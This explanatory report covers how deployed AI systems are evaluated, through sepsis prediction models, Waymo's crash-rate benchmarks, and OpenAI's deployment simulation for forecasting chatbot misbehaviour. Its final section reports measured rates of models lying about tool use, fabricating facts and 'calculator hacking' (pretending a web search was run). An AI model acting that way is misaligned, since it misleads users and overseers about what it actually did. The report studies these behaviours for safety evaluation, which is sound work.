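No single test establishes that a patient has sepsis, so researchers identify cases by applying a set of rules to patient records. Dutta and colleagues evaluated the same model on the same patients under three sets of rules.

| Definition | Main use | Share of encounters with sepsis | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | Clinical research | 2.9% | 0.89 |
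| SEP-1 | Reporting on hospital quality | 1.2% | 0.94 |
| Adult Sepsis Event | Public health surveillance | 2.0% | 0.85 |

Changing the definition of sepsis changed the AUC by 0.09, almost as much as the 0.10 difference between Michigan and MetroHealth. SEP-1 gave the highest AUC, but at every threshold a larger share of flagged patients had sepsis under Sepsis-3, a definition that more than twice as many patients met.

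The time window for counting an alert as correct matters just as much. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model in 2 county emergency departments* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) studied the first version of the model in Houston. Its predictive value was 7.6% when an alert counted as correct only if sepsis followed within six hours, and 31.4% when sepsis at any point in the visit counted. Half of the alerts for patients with sepsis came after the sepsis had begun, so the higher figure counts many late warnings as correct.

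Researchers must also decide whether to evaluate a model per patient or per prediction. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, did both with an untuned copy of the second version at three hospitals near Boston. The usual method gives each patient one score. Tuttle and colleagues used the highest score from the eight hours before sepsis began, or from the whole stay for patients without sepsis, and found an AUC of 0.86. When they instead checked every hour whether recent scores predicted sepsis in the next eight hours, the AUC was 0.62, and predictive value fell from 14.5% to 4%.

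Tuttle and colleagues argue that the usual method overstates the model's performance because it selects scores using knowledge of when sepsis began. Patients without sepsis also tend to go home sooner, so they have fewer chances to cause a false alert. Other hospitals have found a smaller gap between the two methods. Dutta and colleagues reported an AUC of 0.84 for individual predictions over the same eight hours, though their model was tuned and they averaged its results differently.

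Differences in how hospitals define sepsis are differences in measurement, not confounding or effect modification. Two hospitals with identical patients and software would still report different performance figures if they defined sepsis differently. All four of Wong and colleagues' sites used Sepsis-3, so the choice of definition can't explain why their results differed.

### Clinicians' suspicion in the data

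A doctor who suspects sepsis may order antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture or a test for lactate, a chemical that often rises in severe illness. Those orders and their results go into the electronic record, where the model can use them to raise the patient's score. The resulting alert then flags a case that the doctor already suspected.

In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) examined the first version on 77,582 hospital stays at Michigan to find out how much this mattered. In 85% of sepsis cases, at least one such order came before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. Kamran and colleagues then counted only scores from earlier and earlier points in the stay.

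| Scores counted | AUC | Sensitivity | Predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole stay | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before any of these orders as well | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

Before clinicians had acted, the model was no better than guessing. But some of the fall from 0.62 to 0.47 occurred because early predictions are harder, since the record contains less information. Kamran and colleagues built a simple comparison model from vital signs, nursing assessments, demographics and past visits, without any orders. Its AUC fell from 0.60 to 0.51. If the Epic model also lost 0.09 for lack of data, the remaining 0.06 is a rough estimate of how much it depended on clinicians' orders.

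The second version seems to depend on them much less. When Wong and colleagues counted only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture, that version's AUC fell by 0.01 to 0.03. For correct alerts, the median warning came 1.4 to 7.1 hours before that order, depending on the site.

Dutta and colleagues likewise found no drop under Sepsis-3 when they used only scores from before cultures or antibiotics. Using only scores from before the first lactate order lowered the AUC from 0.89 to 0.75, but improved another measure, which rises with the share of alerts that are correct. This improvement would be odd if the model had only lost information, and it suggests that the restriction also changed which patients were in the analysis.

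Even a warning that comes before the official start of sepsis can be late. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment times*, 153 clinicians read descriptions of eight real cases and recommended starting antibiotics an average of seven hours before the patients met the Sepsis-3 definition. Eight cases are too few to generalize the seven-hour figure, but a model trained to predict when patients will meet that definition predicts a time after many doctors would have started antibiotics.

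A doctor's suspicion of sepsis is a confounder when estimating whether alerts help patients, because it affects both who gets an alert, through the orders the doctor places, and what happens to those patients, through the treatment they receive. It also affects who counts as having sepsis, since Sepsis-3 requires both a culture and antibiotics. Testing habits can also be an effect modifier. If one hospital measures lactate in almost everyone who looks unwell and another does so only when a doctor suspects sepsis, a lactate order is much more informative at the second hospital.

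### Alerts that change the outcome

Once staff can see a model's alerts, they can prevent some of the outcomes it predicts, and the more they prevent, the less accurate the model appears. Suppose the model flags 1,000 patients, of whom 250 would develop sepsis without early treatment. If doctors respond quickly and prevent 100 of those cases, the records will show 150 correct alerts and 850 false ones, so the measured predictive value will be 15% instead of 25%.

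Retraining on those records could harm patients. *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2024) shows that a model retrained this way will underestimate the risk, because some patients in the data stayed well only as a result of the earlier alerts. The new model would stop flagging similar patients, who would then miss the early treatment that had protected the others.

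A false alert can also count as correct. It might prompt a doctor to order a culture and antibiotics for someone whose organs are failing for a reason other than infection, and that patient may then meet the Sepsis-3 definition.

Treatments that follow a model's alert are how the alert helps patients, so they are not confounders in the usual sense, and adjusting for them would hide some of the benefit. Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026) nevertheless call them "confounding medical interventions" in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*.

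Wong and colleagues recognised that live alerts might have inflated their results. They point out that staff had already been getting alerts from the old version and that sepsis rates stayed the same after the new one arrived. This is somewhat reassuring, but the overall rate could also stay the same if the alerts added false cases and prevented a similar number of real ones. The comparison between versions also slightly favours the new one, because only its alerts were visible and could prompt the orders that define sepsis.

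Silent tests, in which the software calculates scores but nobody sees them, offer better evidence. Dutta et al. and Tuttle et al. ran the second version silently and found per-patient AUCs of 0.89 and 0.86. Both are within the range from the four live systems, so live alerts probably don't account for much of the second version's high AUC.

### The cost of local testing

Wong and colleagues advise every hospital to test the model on its own patients. In their results, catching 60% of cases at Michigan took a threshold of 14. A hospital whose patients' scores were distributed like Michigan's could therefore miss far more cases than it expected if it copied Emory's threshold of 37.

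Setting up a model at a hospital takes considerable work. Mass General Brigham had to match the model's inputs to its own records and train the model on about 250,000 past encounters. It then ran the model silently for five and a half months, and staff reviewed 35 patients' records to check that the software was applying the sepsis definitions correctly.

Small hospitals also see too few cases to measure a model's performance quickly. Estimating a sensitivity of 60% to within 10 points either way takes about 90 patients with sepsis. Mass General Brigham's two smallest hospitals had 102 between them during the silent test, so each would need about ten months to collect enough. Separate estimates for the emergency department and the wards would take longer, and the patients or the hospital's testing habits might change in the meantime.

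It is also unclear how much of this work is useful. All four of Wong and colleagues' sites had tuned the model, so their results can't show how it would have performed without tuning. Tuttle and colleagues' untuned copy did about as well on the usual measure, but at different hospitals. A small hospital might reasonably start with results from similar hospitals and use a shorter silent test to set its threshold and check for gross errors.

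### Whether the alerts help patients

A model can help patients at every hospital that uses it even if its accuracy varies between them. An Epic spokesperson made a similar point in response to Kamran and colleagues' findings, telling Becker's Hospital Review that organisations with different workflows had published evidence of the model's positive impact on patients. The alerts could even do more good at a hospital where the AUC is lower, if staff there are stretched and would otherwise notice sepsis late. They would add little at a hospital whose doctors already treat nearly every case promptly, even if the AUC there is high.

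However, Dutta and colleagues found only one study suggesting that Epic's own model improves outcomes. The study compared one hospital system before and after it introduced alerts from the model's first version, and the odds of dying in hospital from sepsis fell by 44%. But the study identified sepsis from billing codes, and staff looking harder for sepsis will also record milder cases. Suppose 20 of 100 recorded patients die one year. The next year, 20 of 100 similar patients die, but staff also record 50 mild cases, of whom one dies. The death rate falls from 20% to 14%, although the alerts have saved nobody.

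Randomised trials avoid that problem when they have careful rules about which patients to count. Such trials of several warning systems have had mixed results.

| Trial | What patients or staff received | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One emergency department, 598 patients with sepsis | A warning flag plus a message to a pharmacist | Median time to antibiotics fell from 3.0 to 2.3 hours, and patients had 24.1 instead of 22.5 days alive and out of hospital |
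| Thai hospital, 574 patients with sepsis | A machine-learning alert | 68.4% instead of 60.1% received antibiotics within an hour |
| Staggered introduction of septic shock alerts | Visible alerts from two machine-learning models | 39.0% received the early treatment, compared with 38.9% without alerts |

*Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* (2026) describes the first two trials, and *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML-Enabled Interventions* (2026) describes the third. The first trial tested the flag and the pharmacist together, so the pharmacist may account for much of the improvement. In the Thai trial, the median wait for antibiotics fell only from 50 to 46 minutes, perhaps because care was already fast.

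Reviews that pool many studies report more favourable results. *Effectiveness of automated alerting system compared to usual care for the management of sepsis* (2022) estimates that automated alerts cut the risk of death by 29%. But only 6 of its 36 studies were randomised, and the analysis used the results of the other 30 as its starting point, so any confounding in them carries over into the estimate.

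Hospitals that can't randomise can sometimes estimate an alert's effect by comparing patients who score just above its threshold with those who score just below it. The two groups are nearly alike, but only the first triggers an alert. One team used this method for a different warning, which brings a nurse and a doctor together to discuss a patient who may be deteriorating. Near the threshold, the share of patients who needed an escalation in care was 10.4 percentage points lower with the alert. The method can't measure the effect on patients with much higher scores, who may need help most.

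The SCREEN trial's design addresses several of these problems. According to its *Statistical analysis plan for the Stepped-wedge Cluster Randomized trial of Electronic Early Notification of sepsis*, 45 wards in five hospitals switch on a sepsis alert in random order. Until a ward's turn comes, the software calculates the alerts but hides them, so researchers can identify the patients who would have triggered one. The main outcome is death in hospital from any cause within 90 days, which does not depend on how anyone defines sepsis or which tests a doctor orders.

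## How can safety be compared when systems operate under different conditions?

The companies that run driverless cars choose which cities get them first, whereas the order of wards in the SCREEN trial was random. Waymo opened its driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, then added San Francisco in 2022 and Los Angeles in 2023. Its cars drive on different roads and at different hours from the average driver. To find out whether they drive more safely than people, or than a rival's cars, researchers have to separate the effect of driving skill from the effect of these conditions.

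### What the public records measure

Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*, describe the limits of three kinds of public record.

| Source | What it records | What it cannot show by itself |
|---|---|---|
| California's disengagement reports | Moments when the automation gave up control or a test driver took over, with the miles tested | Which company's cars are safer |
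| Federal crash reports | Crashes of vehicles with automation switched on | How often such cars crash per mile |
| Crash rates against a human benchmark | Crashes per mile, next to those of human drivers in the same area | How the cars would do in other places |

Suppose two companies test identical software. One drives downtown and tells its test drivers to take over whenever they feel uneasy. The other drives on wide suburban roads and tells them to wait until a crash looks likely. The first company will report far more disengagements, even though its software is the same and its testing is more careful. California's Department of Motor Vehicles does not present disengagement reports as comparisons between companies. The reports also omitted testing in other states, on private roads and in simulation, and California has since changed what companies must report.

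The federal crash reports come from the Standing General Order, a rule that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) issued in 2021. A company that drives more will usually report more crashes, and the reports contain no mileage to adjust for this. There are also more reports than crashes. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) reduced 1,692 records to 977 separate incidents, partly because General Motors and its subsidiary Cruise both filed reports on Cruise's crashes. All three researchers work at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American insurers fund.

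Companies also fill in the form differently. For a car with nobody at the wheel, Waymo enters "none" as the type of driver, while Cruise entered a remote operator. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, found that selecting "none" for 2021 to 2024 returns 455 Waymo incidents and one from another company. Towing is also an unreliable sign of a serious crash, because a fleet will tow a barely damaged car that can't resume driving itself. When Jang counted any tow as a sign of a serious crash, reversing crashes made up ten times as large a share of serious crashes for automated cars as for human drivers. No serious reversing crashes remained when Jang counted only tows of the other vehicle.

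A rate per mile corrects for fleet size only if the crashes and the miles come from the same driving. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) divides incidents from several places, including near misses, by autonomous miles driven in California alone. The resulting rate of 1.67 incidents per million miles looks slightly better than the human rate of about 2.1 police-reported crashes, but the paper advises caution about the comparison.

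### Conditions that change a crash rate

Most of the evidence below on place and time comes from Waymo's research on human drivers, described in *Waymo research* (Awan, 2026). The figures on speed and onboard staff come from Teoh and colleagues.

| Condition | Evidence that it matters |
|---|---|
| Road type | Fatal crash rates are 2.3 times as high on surface streets as on freeways |
| City | On surface streets, the fatal crash rate in Memphis is 8.4 times the rate in Boston |
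| Time of day | Between midnight and 4 a.m., crash rates are 2 to 5 times the average on weekdays and 2.5 to 6 times at weekends |
| Speed | 14% of incidents with the automated car stationary were possibly serious enough to report to police, compared with 55% at 45 mph or more |
| Onboard staff | The automated car was the striking vehicle in 1 of 41 such crashes with a driver on board, compared with 11 of 64 with nobody on board to drive |

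The last row mixes companies, so it does not isolate the effect of the staff. But a safety driver can brake before a crash that the software would have caused, so the fleet's record reflects both the driver and the software. In San Francisco, cars with a safety driver crashed about as often per mile as human drivers, according to *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024). This does not show how often the same cars would have crashed without a safety driver.

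Weather limits where a result applies. None of Waymo's main cities gets much snow, so neither its own rate nor its human benchmark can be used to predict rates in a northern city in January.

A fleet can have a higher crash rate than equally skilled human drivers because it drives more at night. Only about 1.5% of human miles fall between midnight and 4 a.m., and Waymo says the share for its cars is about four times as large. If people crashed four times per million miles during those hours and once per million at other times, their overall rate would be 1.045 crashes per million miles. An equally skilled fleet that drove 6% of its miles overnight would crash 1.18 times per million miles, or 13% more often.

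Reporting rules can have a much larger effect. Until June 2025, companies had to report any physical contact, however slight, while human drivers usually report only crashes above a damage threshold, and often don't report even those. Teoh and colleagues therefore read the account of each incident and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police. Waymo's driverless cars covered about 50 million miles in the study. Human drivers in the same areas had 4.06 police-reported crashes per million miles.

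| Waymo incidents counted | Number | Per million miles | Compared with human drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything Waymo reported | 372 | 7.4 | 83% higher |
| Reportable or perhaps reportable to police | 64 | 1.28 | 68% lower |
| Clearly reportable | 25 | 0.50 | 88% lower |

The same cars on the same roads can therefore look almost twice as dangerous as human drivers or eight times safer. Teoh and colleagues chose the middle row as their main result, a cautious choice because it includes every doubtful case. As a check, they looked for signs of police involvement and found them in 68% of the clearly reportable incidents, 42% of the doubtful ones and 16% of the rest.

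### How Waymo calculates its figure

An early study by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, *Comparison of Waymo rider-only crash data to human benchmarks*, covered 7.14 million driverless miles through October 2023. It found 0.41 injury crashes per million miles, 85% below the human benchmark. The rate was very uncertain because it was based on about three crashes.

Waymo has since applied similar methods to far more driving. Its public figures to June 2026 show how a count of crashes becomes a percentage:

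1. Waymo takes its crashes from the federal reports. It counts about 183 in which anyone reported an injury, including people outside its car. It leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its car, and those in which the car was properly parked, because police data would not count a vehicle in those positions.
2. It divides by 271.3 million miles without a human driver, which gives 0.67 per million.
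3. It builds a human benchmark from police records and traffic estimates for passenger vehicles in the same counties, excluding freeways. It counts crashed vehicles, since two cars that collide have one crash between them but each has crashed. Nationally there are 1.9 crashes but 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles.
4. It gives more weight to human driving in the parts of each city where its own cars drive most.
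5. It adjusts for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that never reach the police. If police hear of 68%, dividing by 0.68 raises the human rate by 47%. The final benchmark is 3.77.

reduction = 1 − 0.67 / 3.77 = 82%

With 183 crashes, the 95% interval for the reduction is roughly 79% to 85%, but this reflects only chance, not uncertainty in the benchmark. Without the adjustment for unreported crashes, the benchmark would be about 2.56 and the reduction would be 74%, below the interval. Waymo acknowledges that the uncertainty in this adjustment is hard to calculate and that under-reporting may differ between cities.

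Other outcomes are reassuring on this point. Waymo makes no such adjustment for crashes in which an airbag deployed in any vehicle, and its cars also had 82% fewer of those than the benchmark predicts. They had about 3 crashes with a serious injury or death, compared with the 58 the benchmark predicts.

The newest peer-reviewed study, accepted by *Traffic Injury Prevention* in 2026, also accounts for the time of day and day of the week. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues combined state crash and mileage records with detailed traffic counts from Inrix to estimate how far people drive at each hour. According to Awan, Waymo had 359 fewer injury crashes over 127 million miles than people would have had in the same places at the same times. Waymo's rate was lower in every time window, but 189 of the 359 avoided crashes were between 8 p.m. and 4 a.m., when more people drive drunk or tired. The benefit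 of replacing a sober driver's trip at noon may be much smaller than the average.

These totals also combine every version of Waymo's software. At the existing rate, a new version would have about seven injury crashes in its first 10 million miles. A version that was 50% worse would have about ten, but a version that was no worse could easily have ten by chance. Waymo says it uses other tests to decide whether a new release is ready, and checks that process afterwards against the crash record.

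### What the independent study adds

Teoh and colleagues estimate that Waymo crashed 68% less often than people, with a 95% interval of 60% to 75%. The raw comparison weights cities by where people drive rather than where Waymo does. Reweighting the human rates to Waymo's mix of cities, as in the earlier example with experts and novices, gives about 192 expected crashes. Waymo had 64, which is 67% fewer, so the mix of cities hardly affects the result.

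The results for individual cities differ more. Waymo's rate was 76% lower in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco, but 3% higher in Austin. The Austin figure is based on two crashes and is too uncertain to interpret. For San Francisco, Streetsblog USA (2026) suggests inconsistent police reporting as a possible explanation. The human data support this, since drivers in the San Francisco area had about half as many reported crashes per mile as drivers in Phoenix, but nearly as many injury crashes. Police there may record fewer minor collisions.

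The human benchmark also depends on who calculates it. The next table compares the IIHS study's rates of injury and fatal crashes per million miles for human drivers with those in Waymo's current benchmark. The last column shows Waymo's benchmark without its adjustment for unreported crashes.

| | IIHS | Waymo | Waymo, without the adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 1.36 | 1.95 | 1.33 |
| Los Angeles | 1.75 | 2.49 | 1.69 |
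| Austin | 1.44 | 3.25 | 2.21 |
| San Francisco | 1.28 | 6.71 | 4.56 |

In Phoenix and Los Angeles, the adjustment accounts for nearly all of the difference. In San Francisco, Waymo's benchmark is 3.6 times the IIHS figure even without the adjustment. The IIHS figure covers a large urban area that includes Oakland, while Waymo gives more weight to the dense districts where its cars drive. Waymo's benchmark is probably closer to the risks its cars face, but it also makes the company's result look better. Against the IIHS benchmark, Waymo had 76% fewer injury crashes in San Francisco, compared with the 90% reduction that Waymo reports for its longer record.

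The IIHS study's judgments are independent, but some of its data are mileage figures that Waymo chose to publish and crash accounts that Waymo wrote. An outside audit of the mileage would make the replication much stronger.

### Objections to the comparison

Driverless cars often travel empty, so fewer people are in them to get hurt. In the IIHS study, about half of the Waymo cars in police-reportable crashes had nobody inside. Jang estimates that empty cars explain about 42% of the apparent difference between automated and human-driven vehicles in how often a serious crash injures someone. Waymo replies that its figures include people outside the car, and that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside.

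In the IIHS data, 6 of the 31 empty cars and 15 of the 33 occupied ones had an injury crash, counting crashes with unknown injuries as injury crashes. If the empty cars had been occupied and had the same share of injuries, they would have had about 14 injury crashes instead of 6. By this rough estimate, Waymo's injury rate would be about 66% below the human rate instead of 75%, so empty cars explain some of the difference but not most of it.

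Slow roads are harder to rule out as an explanation for Waymo's advantage. Nearly half of Waymo's reportable crashes were on roads with a limit of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes. Nobody has published Waymo's or human drivers' mileage by speed limit for these areas, so nobody can calculate how much of the advantage comes from slower driving. Some of the slower driving may be a benefit of the technology, if the cars keep to speed limits that people break.

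Critics also argue that the average human driver is too low a standard, because the average includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers. Teoh and colleagues agree that beating this average does not make a car "safe". Waymo says it is measuring its effect on today's roads, and that nobody knows how many miles sober, attentive people drive. Both positions are reasonable, because a city deciding whether to admit robotaxis and a careful driver deciding whether to take one need different benchmarks.

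*IIHS Says Waymo Data Point to Lower Crash Rates in Limited Deployments* (Washington, 2026) reports that the insurance trade group NAMIC wants loss data on frequency, severity, causes and repair costs before its members price automated miles differently. Waymo cites a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, in which its cars had 86% fewer property damage claims and 90% fewer injury claims than recent human-driven models. Comparing them with recent models removes some of the advantage of having new cars, but Waymo employees helped write the study.

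### How many miles without a death are enough?

Deaths are rare, so a fleet can drive a long way without one even if it is no safer than people. Suppose a fleet drives n miles without a death, and each mile independently carries the same small probability p of one. The chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on p is the value at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

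n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For a very small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

The same formula works for any independent trials, such as conversations with a chatbot. For cars, a common American benchmark is 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, just below the range of 1.1 to 1.4 that *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives for the years since 2014. A fleet must drive about 275 million miles (3/1.09 × 100 million) without a death to bring the upper limit down to the benchmark.

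Many safe fleets would fail this test. A fleet with half the human death rate would average 1.5 deaths over that distance and have only a 22% chance of no deaths. After a single death, the limit rises to about 4.7/n, so the fleet would need to drive about 435 million miles to pass.

Teoh and colleagues found no deaths in Waymo's 50 million driverless miles through 2024. If there are no deaths in n miles, the death rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. Here that limit is 6 per 100 million miles, more than five times the national benchmark. Lowering it to the benchmark would take about 275 million miles without a death. Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles by June 2026, but the 3/n rule applies only to a record without deaths, and Waymo does not publish deaths as a separate category. The company says it has too few miles for a meaningful comparison.

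The national rate may also be the wrong benchmark. In the areas and on the types of road the IIHS studied, human drivers had about 2.2 involvements in fatal crashes per 100 million miles. A fleet would need only about 136 million miles without such a crash to bring its limit down to that rate. The calculation assumes that p stays constant, but companies keep changing their software and moving into new cities, and a hundred million miles in Phoenix with old software are weak evidence about the first week of a new version in Boston.

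### Can Waymo be ranked against its rivals?

Cruise stopped driverless operations in October 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had knocked into its path. Teoh and colleagues counted 41 police-reportable crashes of driverless Cruise cars, compared with 64 for Waymo, but had no suitable mileage for Cruise, so they could not compare the two companies' crash rates. Cruise's rate would have been about 2.6 times Waymo's if it had driven a quarter as far, but lower than Waymo's if it had driven just as far.

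Adjusting for total mileage alone would not make the comparison between Cruise and Waymo fair. San Francisco accounted for 78% of Cruise's crashes and 39% of Waymo's. Roads with a speed limit of 25 mph or less accounted for 88% of Cruise's crashes and 48% of Waymo's. A researcher would need both companies' mileage by city and road type to compare their crash rates on the same type of road in the same city.

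Tesla has driven too few driverless miles for a useful comparison. Its cars had covered about 380,000 by late July 2026, according to a Chinese report that credits the news site Electrek, 凤凰网's *IIHS权威认证！Waymo自动驾驶事故率比人类低68%* (2026). At the IIHS rate, human drivers would have about 1.5 police-reported crashes over that distance. Even if Tesla had no crashes, the upper limit on its rate would be 7.9 per million miles, nearly twice the human rate. The public evidence therefore isn't enough to rank Waymo against either company, but it does support the claim that Waymo crashes less often than people where it operates.

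Jang's method doesn't need mileage because it compares the mix of crashes. In a rear-end collision between two vehicles, one strikes the other, so across all human drivers the two roles are equally common. If vehicles get struck roughly in proportion to how much they drive, the ratio of striking to struck shows how prone a group is to hitting others. The ratio for driverless cars was 0.12, meaning they struck another vehicle about once for every eight times they were struck. Abrupt braking could lower the ratio by causing other drivers to hit them more often, but the IIHS study found no sign that people rear-ended Waymo's cars unusually often per mile.

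Without Waymo, the ratio was 0.14, with an interval from 0 to 0.45, so the other companies may be about as good as Waymo at avoiding rear-end collisions, or much worse. The ratio also can't show which company has the fewest crashes overall, because a fleet could rarely hit the car in front and still crash often at junctions.

### Two ways to make comparisons fairer

The RAVE checklist (Retrospective Automated Vehicle Evaluation) sets out how to compare the crash records of automated and human-driven vehicles. Under the checklist, researchers should match the types of crash they count, how they measure exposure, the places, the types of road and the driving conditions, and should address differences in reporting. Researchers from Waymo and the IIHS wrote it with others, which helps them use consistent methods but makes their studies somewhat less independent of each other.

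One of its recommendations is to report crashes per mile rather than miles per crash. Suppose one fleet drives 1 million miles per crash where people drive 750,000, and another drives 500,000 where people drive 250,000. Both fleets drive 250,000 more miles per crash than people do, but the first has 25% fewer crashes per mile and the second has 50% fewer.

The "evaluation contract" that Lin and colleagues proposed in September 2026 is broader and is meant for any deployed AI system. Like the argument-based approach to exams, it starts from the claim that someone wants to make. It then requires five things, which the table applies to the claim that Waymo has fewer injury crashes than human drivers.

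| What to specify | For the Waymo claim |
|---|---|
| The capability and the outcome that represents it | Avoiding crashes in which anyone reports an injury, whoever is at fault |
| Exposure | Miles without a human driver, but with no public breakdown by speed limit |
| The conditions the claim covers | Surface streets in a few cities with little snow |
| How events enter the data | Company reports for Waymo, and police reports with gaps for people |
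| Who controls the data and the comparison | Waymo supplies the miles, and the IIHS has judged the crashes separately |

Lin and colleagues have not tested the contract in practice, and a company could complete it honestly and still choose a convenient benchmark. Its main advantage is that agreeing on the claim with a regulator before deployment lets the company record the exposure data it will need, which may be impossible to reconstruct later. Teoh and colleagues recommend a version of this for cars, in which NHTSA would require every company to report its miles by month and location, with separate totals for driverless and supervised operation.

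## Can earlier traffic predict how a new model will behave after release?

Waymo could compile its crash record only after its cars had driven the miles. A company about to release a new chatbot wants to know beforehand how often it will fail in ordinary use, but ordinary safety tests don't measure this. Testers pick difficult prompts, so a model that fails 5% of a test might fail on one in a thousand ordinary messages or one in a million.

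OpenAI has tried to forecast these rates by replaying conversations that people had with an earlier model. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes the method and compares its forecasts with what happened after release.

### Replaying old conversations with a new model

Deployment simulation has five steps. Here X is the new model and Y is one already in use.

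1. The team draws user messages at random from recent conversations with Y. It keeps everything up to and including each message and deletes the rest.
2. X answers the message in a copy of the product's environment.
3. An automated audit searches X's answers for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
4. The team fixes the instructions for a grader, which is another AI model, and counts how often each kind of misbehaviour occurs. These rates are the forecast, and the team freezes them.
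5. After release, the same grader counts the same misbehaviour in real conversations with X.

Williams and colleagues write the forecast as r(X→Y), the rate of a given misbehaviour when X answers messages from conversations with Y. The rate after X's release is r(X). For example, r(5.4→5.2) is the forecast for GPT-5.4 based on conversations with GPT-5.2, and it is good if it is close to r(5.4).

Replaying removes confounding by differences between users, because a team can give X and Y the same messages. The conversations are still slightly artificial, because X has to continue from Y's earlier answers, which it might never have given, and nobody replies to what X writes. In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns did not improve the estimates much.

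The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with the "Thinking" versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, from August 2025 to March 2026. It covered 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven concern harmful content, such as harassment or help with violent crime, and most of the other nine are forms of dishonesty, such as inventing the results of a tool.

Williams and colleagues excluded temporary chats, conversations with attached files, and everything from OpenAI's staff, its Enterprise customers, the API and Codex. They also had no data from people who don't let OpenAI use their conversations to improve its models. These exclusions and gaps could cause selection bias, because someone with an embarrassing or dangerous request may well prefer a temporary chat. Checking the forecasts against real use would not reveal the bias, since the same exclusions apply after release. Grader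 errors can also go unnoticed, because the same grader is used before and after release. If it misses one type of harassment both times, the forecast will look accurate although both figures are too low.

### How accurate were the forecasts?

Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with two simpler methods. One was OpenAI's existing test of difficult prompts, real messages that had made earlier models misbehave. The other was to assume that every rate would match the previous model's.

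The simplest prediction is whether a misbehaviour will become more or less common. Across three releases, OpenAI had results from both the simulation and the difficult prompts for 13 cases in which the real rate changed at least 1.5-fold. The simulation got the direction right in 12 of them (92%) and the difficult prompts in 7 (54%).

Three of those cases involve extremism, and they account for much of the gap. None of the models gave extremist answers to the difficult prompts, so that method predicted no change and was wrong all three times. Without extremism, the simulation was right in 9 of 10 cases and the difficult prompts in 7. The simulated rates for extremism were also only about 1 or 2 per 100,000, so a few answers either way could have reversed the simulation's predictions. And a company can't know before release which rates will change a lot. When small changes are included, the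 simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases and the difficult prompts in 16.

Predicting the actual rate of a misbehaviour is harder. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5. Across 60 forecasts, predicted and real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. But some misbehaviours are a hundred times as common as others, so the previous model's rates would also correlate strongly with the new model's.

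The next table gives some results for GPT-5.4, per 100,000 answers. "Calculator hacking" means that the model uses the web browser tool as a calculator but behaves as though it had run a search.

| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2 in real use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in real use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
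| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation correctly predicted that lying about tools would triple. But OpenAI would have predicted the rates of harassment, fabricated facts and calculator hacking more accurately by assuming they would not change.

The simulation did not predict better than that assumption over all 20 kinds of misbehaviour combined. Williams and colleagues scored each method by the probability its forecast gave to the counts they later observed. The simulation scored better on 11 of the 20 kinds, but its average score was slightly worse. Their significance test gave p = 0.66, so results at least this favourable to the simulation would occur about two thirds of the time if neither method were better.

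The simulation was more accurate than assuming no change on 8 of the 11 rates that changed at least 1.5-fold and on 3 of the 9 that changed less. Splitting the rates this way favors the simulation, because assuming no change is bound to do badly on rates that changed. But a company that always assumes no change will never get a warning, so a forecast that sometimes gives one can be useful even if it is no more accurate on average.

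The comparison also depends on which set of forecasts one uses. The team registered its first set on 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4 came out. It then improved the simulation and registered a new set on 20 April, after the release but before anyone on the team had looked at the outcomes. After seeing the outcomes, it found two mistakes in its figures, both favouring the simulation. One was an entry of 74 instead of 267.7 for GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts.

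| Forecasts | p-value against no change | p-value against difficult prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 6 March, before release | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| 20 April, after improving the simulation | 0.20 | 0.006 |
| Final, with corrected figures | 0.66 | 0.047 |

The final p-value of 0.047 favours the simulation, but Williams and colleagues do not treat it as confirmation, because they made the corrections after seeing the outcomes. The only forecasts they made entirely before release were not clearly better than those from either of the simpler methods.

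### Finding a fault that nobody had listed

Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1. When Williams and colleagues later simulated that release, their automated audit found the behaviour, so they conclude that the method would have caught it in time. They know of no other new misbehaviour of this kind in the period they studied. Finding one fairly common fault is limited evidence that the audit would find others.

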